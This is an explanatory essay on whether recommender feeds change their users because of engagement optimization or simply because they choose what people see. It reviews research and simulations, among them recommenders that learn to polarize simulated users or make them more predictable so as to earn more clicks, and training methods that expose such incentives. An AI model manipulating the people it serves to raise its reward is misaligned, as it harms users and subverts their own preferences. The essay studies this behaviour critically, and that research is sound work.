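# Whether Recommender Systems Change Their Users Through What They Optimize or Through Choosing What People See

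## What the question asks

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as posts, videos, songs or products. Social media feeds are the most familiar case. Few people spend long enough on Instagram or Snapchat to see even half of what the accounts they follow post, so on the large platforms a recommender system decides which part they see. Over months, the selection may change what a user notices, which accounts they follow, what sort of post they open out of habit, and sometimes what they believe. A lasting change of this kind is user reshaping if the system caused it.

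There are two rival explanations of why recommender systems change their users. One is the optimization target, the quantity that engineers train or tune a system to raise. On many platforms the target is some form of engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes, comments, viewing time and return visits. If a changed user clicks more than an unchanged one, tuning for engagement pushes the system towards changing the user. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has argued that a system built to maximize clicks gets more of them by making its users more predictable.

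The other explanation attributes the change to the information channel, the route by which selected and ordered information reaches a person, whatever the selection is for. An editor who decides what a million people read will influence them whether she picks the stories for profit, out of conscience or at random. The two explanations call for different remedies. If the optimization target causes the change, replacing clicks with a less harmful target should remove most of the problem. But if the channel causes it, a new target changes the direction of the feed's influence without stopping it.

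### How a feed is made

*Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (Eckles, 2021) explains plainly how recommender systems work. Eckles, an MIT professor who had earlier worked on Facebook's feed, gave it as testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Engineers' recent descriptions of their own systems closely match this account.

The software first gathers candidate posts. Scoring every post on a platform for every user would take too much computation, so a less computationally demanding model or a set of simple rules first reduces the number, as Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). Some candidates come from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. The code that X published in January 2026 mixes both, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Chen, Wang and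 colleagues, engineers at Meta, report in *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) that Instagram's last ranking stage orders a few hundred candidates.

Next the system predicts what this user would do with each candidate, using large statistical models trained on records of what people saw and how they responded. Instagram's models estimate, among other things, the chance that the viewer will like the post, comment on it, save it, send it to someone or follow the account behind it, and how many seconds they will spend on it. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's past rate of liking things, so a high prediction often reflects a viewer's habit of liking nearly everything.

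Then the system folds the predictions into a single score, usually a weighted sum:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + … + w(hide) × P(hide)

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight. Unwelcome actions, such as hiding a post, get negative weights. The post with the highest score goes to the top.

The weights matter a great deal, as an old set from Twitter illustrates. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relays figures from a file in the company's 2023 code release. Taken at face value, they count a like as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking one post, a 2% chance of retweeting it and a 0.1% chance of replying. That post scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.027, or about 0.10. A second post, with a 2% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and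 a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.29. The second post scores about three times as high because replies are weighted so heavily, even though the viewer is much less likely to like it.

Platforms apply hand-written rules last. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes LinkedIn applying "business logic" to the finished list. Platforms commonly have rules against showing, say, five posts in a row from the same person.

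Managers sometimes choose the weights by judgment. More often, Eckles explained, companies run randomized tests that give users different weights, and keep the set that does best on company-wide measures such as the share of days on which people log in, revenue, or answers to a satisfaction survey. Instagram automates this search. Optimization therefore happens at two levels. Each prediction concerns one user and one post at that moment, while companies choose the weights to improve longer-term measures, including whether people come back. Eckles stressed that established platforms generally do not just maximize short-run engagement.

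Engagement is also a record of behavior, and people react to many things they think poorly of. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality news. The study screened out people without such a gap, so it can't show how common the gap is. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reordered people's Twitter feeds by values they had chosen themselves, and the new order had no correlation with the engagement order. So the optimization target plainly changes what people see, but it is much less clear whether it also explains how they change.

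### Feeds that predict nothing

The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Users of Mastodon, a decentralized social network that orders its main feeds this way, often describe this as "not using an algorithm", according to interviews in *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025). The description is understandable, since the feed doesn't model the user or optimize a company metric, and anyone can check the order against the timestamps.

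A chronological feed is still a rule of selection, and it favors accounts that post often. Users don't read to the bottom, so these accounts take up most of what they do read. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) builds this into its mathematical model of a chronological feed, where the chance of seeing a followed account is proportional to the number of its posts. On that assumption, an account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times the exposure of one that posts once. What users see also depends on when they open the app, since someone who opens it at seven in the morning sees the night's posts and someone who opens it at noon sees others.

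Popularity ranking puts the most reshared posts first, either for everyone or for everyone in a group. It also needs no prediction about the individual, and it favors posts that got ahead early, since being at the top brings them more reshares. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) compares the two simple rules in a simulation and predicts that neither will track quality, because new messages push out old ones regardless of merit under recency ranking, while old favorites can keep out new messages under popularity ranking. Simple rules are also easy to manipulate. During the 2019 Indian general election, Eckles and co-workers observed organized groups coordinating their tweets to push dozens of political hashtags onto Twitter's trending list.

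Unlike both of these, engagement ranking orders items differently for each person, based on guesses about that person. That makes it the obvious candidate for changing users, but the other two could change them as well.

### Three questions about influence

People who argue over whether feeds influence their users tend to conflate the influence's size, its direction, and whether it is a goal or a side effect. These are separate questions, and evidence on one often doesn't answer the others.

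The size of an effect is hard to judge without a comparison. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the feeds of several thousand Americans for six months and lowered an index of hostility between the parties by only about 0.03 standard deviations. In other units, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the change offset about two and a half years of widening.

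Which way a ranking skews what people see is a separate question. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that Twitter's engagement ranking gave extra reach to emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) uses feeds collected in February 2023 and finds that the ranking increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning or neutral ones, whichever party the reader belonged to. Both findings are about what people saw and don't by themselves show that anyone changed.

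The question of aim is the hardest, and it is the one on which the two explanations differ. Influence is aimed if the system would stop or alter it once it no longer served the optimization target, and incidental if it would continue even if it did nothing for the target. A baker who vents his oven over the pavement because the smell sells bread has an aimed influence on passers-by, and would move the vent if the smell stopped selling. If the vent just happens to be there, the smell makes people just as hungry, but the influence is incidental. The baker intends the effect, but software can have an aimed influence that no engineer intended, because aim depends only on what the system would do under other conditions. For the same reason, measuring how much people changed cannot show whether the influence was aimed, however good the measurement.

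### Influence compared with what

Every claim that a feed influenced someone is a comparison with a baseline, which may be another ranking, no system at all, or the same person at an earlier time. Researchers do not agree on which baseline to use. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed, as did Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Stray and colleagues tested new feeds against each platform's default ranking.

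The choice of baseline can change how a result is described. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* reports an experiment during the 2020 US election in which researchers moved some Facebook users to a chronological feed. Those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources and less uncivil content. These are effects of the chronological feed if Facebook's ranking is the baseline, but if the chronological feed is the baseline, Facebook's ranking reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources and increased exposure to uncivil content.

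A chronological feed is not neutral, because it draws on the list of accounts a person follows, and the platform's earlier recommendations helped shape that list. Lum and Lazovich show how far this can mislead with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. The ranking gives some accounts an undeserved boost, and any account that appears in a user's feed has a 5% chance of gaining that user as a follower. After 50 rounds, they compare how often the boosted accounts appear under the biased ranking with how often they would appear in a chronological feed. If the boost has been constant throughout, the comparison shows no amplification, however strong the boost, because the follow lists have absorbed the same bias. If the simulation starts from an unbiased history instead, the same comparison shows the favored accounts getting about four times the exposure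 when the boost is large. Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that real people do not follow accounts at random, but the mechanism does not depend on random following.

A feed's effect can also change over time. Eckles asked the senators to imagine a relative with opposite politics who posts about politics constantly. An engagement ranking hides most of the political posts and shows the ones about family news and fishing. If the user switches to a chronological feed, she sees far more opposing opinion for a week, then gets fed up and unfollows the relative, and sees none after that. Comparing the two feeds on a single afternoon would suggest that the chronological feed shows her more opposing opinion, when in the long run it shows her less.

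And some services have no obvious default. A hundred items can be ordered in more than 10^156 ways, and none of those orders is clearly the natural one on TikTok or YouTube, where much of what people watch comes from accounts they never chose. A feed can have zero influence only relative to some other feed.

### Two rounds of clicks

A toy example with made-up numbers illustrates these distinctions. A feed shows a user one item, either calm or heated, in each of two rounds. At the start, the user clicks a calm item with probability 0.5 and a heated one with probability 0.4. Seeing a heated item in round one changes the user by raising the probability of clicking a heated item to 0.8, while the probability for a calm item stays at 0.5.

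Engineers train a myopic system only on the immediate result of each choice. In round one, it compares 0.5 expected clicks with 0.4 and shows the calm item. Calm items don't change the user, so it makes the same comparison in round two and shows another, for a total of 1.0 expected clicks.

A far-sighted system, trained on results summed over many steps, compares whole sequences. Two calm rounds yield 1.0 clicks, one of each yields 0.9 in either order, and two heated rounds yield 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. So the system chooses heated both times, which gets 0.1 fewer clicks in the first round but more in the second, and changes every user it serves.

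A feed that chooses by coin toss in each round has no target, yet it has changed half its users after round one. It collects 1.0 expected clicks (0.45 in the first round and 0.55 in the second, averaged over changed and unchanged users), the same as the myopic system. Click totals alone therefore cannot distinguish the two, even though the myopic system changes nobody. The coin toss's measured effect also depends on the baseline, since it changes half the users compared with the myopic feed but leaves half unchanged compared with the far-sighted feed.

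Weakening the payoff shows which influence is aimed. If seeing a heated item raises the later chance of a click only to 0.55, below the break-even point of 0.6, then showing heated items twice yields 0.95. That is less than 1.0, so the far-sighted system switches to calm items and stops changing anyone. The coin still changes half the users. The far-sighted system's influence was therefore aimed and the coin's is incidental, even though in the original setting a user changed by one was indistinguishable from a user changed by the other.

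The myopic system leaves users unchanged in this example because calm items have the higher starting probability. If the probabilities were swapped, so that heated items began at 0.5 and calm ones at 0.4, it would open with a heated item and change every user. Although the system is tuned for clicks, this influence would still be incidental, because it would have shown the same item even if users had not changed. Evidence that an engagement-tuned feed changed people is therefore not by itself evidence that it changed them because the change increased engagement.

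## The case that the optimization target reshapes users

The best-known claim that feeds change people because doing so serves the optimization target comes from *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping advanced AI under human control. Russell considers an algorithm that selects content to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it shows. He writes that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than the obvious one of showing people what they already like. The philosophy blogger Murray quotes this passage in *Algorithms That Change Us*.

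A feed can get more clicks from a user with predictable preferences because it chooses what to show. Suppose Ann clicks on half of the football posts she sees and half of the political ones, while Ben clicks on 10% of the football posts and 90% of the political ones. Averaged over the two topics, both click on 50% of posts. But a feed that has learned their preferences gets 0.5 clicks per post from Ann, whatever it shows her, and 0.9 from Ben by showing him only politics. If the feed could give Ann the same preferences as Ben, it would get 80% more clicks from her without finding better posts.

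Russell suggests that people with extreme political views tend to be like Ben, and he finds it hard to imagine a category of article that reliably attracts die-hard centrists. He then argues that the algorithm, like any rational agent, learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its reward.

He repeated the argument in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), a video interview, and added that the change can come in very small steps, since a feed can nudge someone hundreds of times a day. He also acknowledged that the argument relied on theory. He said outsiders can't see the platforms' records, and that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built".

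The argument depends on three conditions. Some kinds of user must yield more clicks than others, and a feed must be able to turn one kind into another. Training must also connect the two, by crediting the system for clicks that arrive long after the post that led to them. The models that followed Russell's book mostly assume the first two conditions and are used to test the third.

### Incentives that training can hide

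Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself caused. A feed could cause such a shift by driving away users who are hard to predict, or by changing what the remaining users want.

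Such shifts aren't always bad. A good collision-warning system prevents the crashes it predicts, and so changes its own data as its designers hoped. The recommender is a problem because its engineers set accuracy as the goal without restricting how the system could achieve it.

Krueger and colleagues then distinguish several ideas that people often confuse when they discuss a system's incentives. An incentive is *present* if some behavior would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. The system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For instance, a recommender might score better if its unpredictable users left, but never learn to drive them out because its training data don't record who came back. That incentive is present but hidden, and engineers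 could reveal it by accident if they switched to a different training method, even without changing the optimization target.

Hiding a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences does not give it an incentive to preserve them, so the recommender may still change them incidentally.

Krueger and colleagues built a prediction problem small enough to work out by hand to see which training methods reveal the incentive. At every step, a learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ² when a switch is on and zero when it is off. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the switch is off at the next step. Otherwise it is on.

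For a number with mean zero and variance v, predicting a gives an expected squared error of v + a². So a learner that predicts zero for both numbers has an expected loss of

σ² + 1

at every step. Predicting just above 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the current loss, but it turns off the switch and removes σ² from the next one. A learner that does this every time settles at about

0 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.25

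per step. The deliberately bad prediction pays whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, the loss falls from 2 to 1.25. The bad prediction plays the part of a recommendation that does poorly today but leaves the user easier to predict tomorrow.

With ordinary training, the learners passed the test, meaning that they did not exploit the switch. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. For y₂ that direction is, on average, towards zero. The reduction in error on y₁ comes a step later and is not part of the calculation, so the incentive does not affect training.

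Population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and compares them at intervals, often failed. After each comparison, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. In this experiment it ranked the learners by their loss on the last step of the interval. A learner that had happened to predict more than 0.5 for y₂ one step earlier had its switch off on that last step, so it tended to rank well and be copied. Selection among learners therefore favored the bad prediction, even though no single learner's updates did. Failures were more common with large populations, which are more likely to contain such an outlier, and with short intervals, which make selection more frequent.

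A short horizon is also harder to guarantee than it sounds. In another test, Krueger and colleagues trained agents to count only the immediate reward in a prisoner's dilemma played against their own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current reward by 0.5 and raised the next one by 1, so the agents should always have defected. Yet in three of five runs with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last move, so it usually cooperated after cooperating (reward 0) and defected after defecting (reward −0.5). That kept its estimates for the two actions about level, even though defecting earns 0.5 more after either move.

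The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. It brought behavior in both tests close to normal. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, where agents in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Its users belong to several types, each with its own interests and loyalty, meaning how often its members visit. The recommender chooses the top article for each visitor. Seeing an article always increases that type's interest in the topic, and loyalty rises or falls depending on how much the type likes the article.

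All the recommenders changed their users because the researchers had built that change into the simulation, so the comparison that matters is between training methods. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also moved users' interests sooner and further, and it changed the mix of users faster. Typically, all the users were of a single type after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training was associated with larger changes in users among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, but with smaller changes among less accurate ones. Context swapping, the only remedy offered, did not work well in this simulation, which was the setting that most resembled a feed.

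### Recommenders that plan ahead

The planning in those experiments arose indirectly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first circulated in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied a recommender designed to plan. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a sequence of actions. Here the reward was clicks over a session of 30 political posts.

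In the simulation, the recommender picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each post. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. The other four users range from moderate left to strong right. The one way the recommender can change users is by showing partisans a post from the other side, which makes them more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a ceiling of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies which found that exposure to opposing views can polarize social media users, and they describe it as a great simplification.

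The trained recommender began sessions with left-wing users by showing them mostly centrist and left-wing posts for the first quarter, which revealed what sort of users they were. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked. It then switched to left-wing posts for the second half, and the users clicked on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation gave it no way to polarize the centrist user, who got posts that suited a centrist's tastes. The same pattern appeared with partisan users who were not part of its training.

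Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. With fifteen left-wing posts still to come, this detour increases total expected clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each by more than 0.02. With only one post to come, it would have to raise the chance by more than 0.3. The far-sighted system in the two-round example made the same kind of trade, but this system had to learn it by trial and error.

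Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that picks sources at random for the first third of the session, then sticks with whichever has received the most clicks per post. It collected about as many clicks as the trained recommender. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy when a much less manipulative one would have done about as well. But the result also suggests that the incentive to polarize was weak, even in a simulation built to include it. The crude rule also polarizes users somewhat by accident, since about three of the ten random posts it shows a partisan come from the other side. Some of its clicks may therefore come from polarization too.

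*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for predicting such changes before a company deploys a new recommender. The method trains a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model infers each user's current preferences and predicts how they would change under an untried recommender. In simulation, its estimates were nearly as good as those of a benchmark that used the true rules by which preferences changed. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

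Deciding which of the predicted changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" instead of defining bad changes, and penalize a recommender when its users change in ways that differ from these. One safe shift is no change. The other, which they call the natural shift, is whatever would have happened under a feed that picks posts at random. This approach is deliberately cautious, and it penalizes harmless changes along with harmful ones. It could penalize a recommender for getting someone interested in gardening.

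In the simulation, users choose less randomly when their tastes lie in certain regions, so a recommender gains engagement by moving their tastes there. The table gives each recommender's total engagement, along with scores for the same choices based on the tastes users started with and on the tastes they would have had under the random feed.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
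|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but judged by the users' original preferences, what they were choosing had slightly negative value. The penalty largely corrected this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that a company might not consider slight. When they trained the recommenders on the learned model of users instead of the true one, the drop was smaller, from 6.40 to 5.48.

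The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the far-sighted one, only less strongly. Even the random feed moved them, though towards a different region. So lengthening the horizon enlarged a change that the myopic recommender already caused.

### Later models

These are early results, from 2020 to 2022, and none of the experiments used real people. Krueger and colleagues built the shift into their news service, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive. The simulations show that training can find a way to score higher by changing users if one exists and the horizon is long enough, but they can't show that one exists on Instagram.

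*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to any AI system whose actions can change what a person wants, including chat models trained on user feedback. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates this and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, each counted as he gives it, will convert him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have this kind of objective, since each click expresses the user's preferences at that moment.

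Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences protects him in this case. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, the same rule has the system keep recommending conspiracy content to him indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in the 2024 paper, and each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. They also find that a shorter horizon is only a partial remedy, because it can remove some incentives to influence people and create others. Russell had already noted part of this difficulty in the World Economic Forum interview, where he pointed out that no one can simply forbid a system to change its users' preferences, since reading the *Financial Times* changes them too.

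Other models give users a more active role. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) describes people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations in order to protect the opinions they started with. Under certain conditions, recommendations have no direct long-run effect on such a user's opinion. The earlier simulations left this possibility out. If many people behave like this, there is less to gain from using a feed to change them.

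### The "clicks now" objection

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) asks readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, what evidence supports Russell's passage. zdgroff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones do, because making people more predictable seems difficult. Any gain from it would probably be lost in the noise, or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

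Another member, reallyeli, replied with a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. Seeing it may well make them more extreme, and then they click on more of it. On this account, users change and engagement rises as a result, as Russell says, but the algorithm would have chosen the same posts even if the users had not changed.

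The discussion then stalled for a while over whether an algorithm can "intend" anything. SamClarke, a third member, thought the question didn't matter if changing users is a good way to do well in training. Reallyeli stopped using the word and asked whether training would produce a system that showed less extreme content if such content did not make people more predictable. Reallyeli guessed that it would not, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term anyway.

 

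Showing a user posts they seldom click would distinguish the two explanations, because it doesn't help a system that maximizes only immediate clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did this with a left-wing user for a quarter of the session. Showing heated posts that are popular from the start fits either explanation.

A recommender can cause lasting changes without planning them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign as part of its content moderation. Engagement was still higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this largely to the recommender, which had learned from users' behavior during the campaign and shifted their feeds from some categories of content to others. This is evidence of a loop between feed and user that continues after the campaign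 that triggered it, but a system that optimizes only for the next click would produce the same loop.

The objection does less damage to the broader case against the optimization target. If extreme posts top the feed because they get clicks, a company that stops rewarding clicks will probably show fewer of them, and any effect they have on people should shrink. The objection removes Russell's claim that the system gains from the change in the user. This affects the choice of remedy, because shortening the system's time horizon would help if Russell is right but do little if reallyeli is.

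### What deployed feeds optimize

Much of the public evidence on ranking favors the objection. Twitter and Instagram score each post by adding up predictions about that post, and the sum includes no term for whether the post will make the user more likely to click next month.

Follows are a partial exception. Instagram predicts whether a person will follow an account, which is an immediate action but changes what they see from then on. If the score rewards follows, even a myopic system is optimized to change users in one way, by getting them to follow more accounts. zdgroff acknowledged a similar possibility on YouTube, where introducing a viewer to a new channel can earn clicks on its later videos, but didn't count it as changing the viewer's preferences.

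The randomized tests that Eckles described introduce the longer horizon, because companies keep the weights that do best on measures such as days logged in. This resembles population-based training. If one set of weights brings people back partly by changing them, and the test lasts long enough for that to happen, the company will tend to choose that set without knowing why it did better. Noise protects against this less here, since each result averages over a great many users. Context swapping would mean rotating users between versions during the test, which would prevent the company from measuring which version brings people back.

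The resemblance is limited because a company that adjusts a few dozen weights has much less control over behavior than population-based training does. Population-based training copies every parameter of the winning learner, which Krueger and colleagues note gives it unusually direct control. The company can favor replies over likes, but it can't select a plan to show one user three weeks of opposing views and then switch.

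Reinforcement learning could find such a plan, and platforms have used the method. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2022 that optimizing for long-term engagement was a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta producing significant gains in real use. A commenter replying to zdgroff pointed to a Facebook experiment that used reinforcement learning to adjust notifications. The commenter noted that Facebook had chosen a technique that can plan ahead, but that a myopic one might have worked equally well. A system can increase long-term engagement by changing what people enjoy or by learning what they will still enjoy next month, so these gains don't show that it changed its users.

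Some proposals to make feeds better for people would lengthen the optimization horizon further. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), which models an algorithm that keeps learning while its user's preferences change, describes a proposal to replace time spent with the probability that a user returns as the optimization target. Return visits are arguably a better sign that people value a service, since clickbait can hold someone's attention for an hour and still discourage them from returning. But rewarding a system for visits a month later also increases its incentive to form habits in users now.

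In the forum thread, reallyeli suggested an experiment that would bear directly on Russell's claim: give the algorithm a choice between a post that is likely to get a click and one that is less likely to, but that polarizes the people who do click. On a live platform, researchers could look for posts that a feed keeps showing to people who rarely click them, and that make those people click more on something else later. This would leave some doubt, because feeds also show unpromising posts to collect information about a user. Researchers would also need to check whether the feed stops showing the posts once they no longer lead to later clicks.

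## The case that choosing what people see is enough

If choosing what people see is enough to change them, a feed can change its users even when changing them doesn't improve what it is optimized for. The clearest way to test this is to remove engagement optimization. Researchers have done so by ordering songs, Reddit posts and search results according to a fixed rule, by rotation or by hand, and recording what people chose.

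### A music market run eight times

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download any they liked. The bands were so obscure that neither a college radio DJ nor a music editor recognized any of them. The two experiments had 14,341 participants, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers.

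In each experiment, the site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to choose songs independently, seeing only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so comparing them shows how differently the same market can turn out when it runs again.

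In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, they appeared in a single column, sorted by number of downloads in each of the eight worlds and shuffled for the people choosing independently. Sorting strongly affected what people listened to. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that a visitor to the unsorted worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and about a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the sorted worlds, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

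Downloads also became more unequal. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. Among people choosing independently, it was 0.24 in the first experiment and 0.19 in the second. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the unsorted worlds and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the sorted ones. Salganik and Watts compare the gap to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria. The switch from a grid to a column can't explain the greater inequality in the sorted worlds, because inequality among people choosing independently was slightly lower with the column.

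Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The songs that independent listeners liked best never did very badly, and the ones they liked least never did very well, but almost any other result was possible. According to Salganik and Watts, someone who predicted songs' download shares in a sorted world from their exact shares among people choosing independently would have only 16% less error than someone who guessed that every song would do equally well. A repeat with 2,930 mostly older and more international participants compared two sorted worlds with a group choosing independently, and success was again more unequal and less predictable in the sorted worlds.

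Downloads are a kind of engagement, but the site used them only to set the order of the songs. Nobody tuned the order to raise downloads, and the site would have kept the same rule if they had fallen. In the second experiment, people in the sorted worlds downloaded slightly fewer songs each than people choosing independently (1.41 against 1.52), although in the repeat they downloaded more (1.39 against 1.16). The ranking's influence was therefore incidental, because it didn't depend on whether it produced more downloads.

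Stronger evidence comes from a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), which inverted the popularity information so that unpopular songs appeared to be the favorites. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. The inverted order changed what people chose even though overall downloads fell, which would have given a system optimized for downloads a reason to abandon it.

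The music experiments can't separate the effect of a song's position from the effect of knowing that other people liked it, because the sorted list combined the two. An experiment on position alone would have to move the same item up and down a page while changing nothing else about it.

### The same posts in different places

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, did this with screenshots of r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts. They recruited 585 American adults who had used Reddit and showed each of them three screenshots of ten posts. Participants had two minutes per screenshot to pick one to three posts to read more about. The researchers rotated the order of the posts, which moved each post up or down the page but almost always kept the same posts next to it. Only some participants saw the number of upvotes and comments on each post.

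Participants chose the post at the top of the screenshot about 36% of the time and the post in ninth place about 22% of the time. After adjusting for the posts themselves and for participants' interests, Chan and colleagues found that a post at ranks 6 to 10 had roughly 40% lower odds of being chosen than the same post at rank 1. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself fell by less than the odds did.

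In Chan and colleagues' study, moving a post from the lower half of the page to the top raised its odds of being chosen by about two thirds. That was more than the difference associated with interest in the post's topic, since the odds were 40% higher when a participant had said beforehand that the topic interested them. But when the researchers asked participants how they had chosen, 94% mentioned the content of the posts and only 4.6% mentioned position.

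Showing the upvotes and comments made no detectable difference. In the music experiments, by contrast, download counts affected people's choices even when the songs were in random order. The results may differ because a post has to be popular to appear on r/popular, so the counts there do little to distinguish the posts. Either way, the effect of position on Reddit did not depend on participants knowing what other people had liked.

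Participants also rated six posts from each screenshot on whether they seemed personally relevant, misleading or well made. They chose higher-ranked posts more often, but position had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. The experiment was brief and artificial, since participants chose from static images and didn't go on to read anything.

### Measuring the power to steer

The size of these effects matters as much as their existence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a general measure of how far a company can move the people who use its system. For each user u, let z(u) be some record of what they do now, such as the minutes they spend on political videos. Let z_f(u) be what they would do if the company took action f, such as switching to a different ranking. The company's performative power is

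P = max over f of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where dist is a chosen measure of how far apart two records are, and E takes the expected value because behavior is partly random. In words, performative power is the average change in behavior under whichever available action would change it most.

Performative power counts changes that would cancel out in an ordinary average. If a new ranking makes one viewer watch ten more minutes of political videos a day and another watch ten fewer, their average stays the same. But each viewer's behavior has changed by ten minutes, so the company's performative power over the two is at least ten minutes. It may be higher, because another ranking might have changed their behavior more.

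Performative power suits the channel explanation because an investigator can estimate it without knowing what the company is optimizing, or whether it is optimizing anything. It also clarifies that the explanation is about what a company could do. A company may have a great deal of performative power without using it. The amount measured depends on which behavior the investigator records, so a company could have a lot of power over what people click and very little over what they believe.

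Hardt and colleagues also show how performative power limits the gains from deliberately changing users. They compare a company that trains its model on existing data with one that chooses its model knowing how people will respond to it. Each company wants accurate predictions, and its loss measures how wrong they are. Then

loss without steering − loss with steering ≤ 4 × L × P

where L measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data. If P is close to zero, steering people gains the company almost nothing, and it may as well predict them as they are. Russell's argument that a system will make its users more predictable therefore has force only where the system can move them a good deal in the first place.

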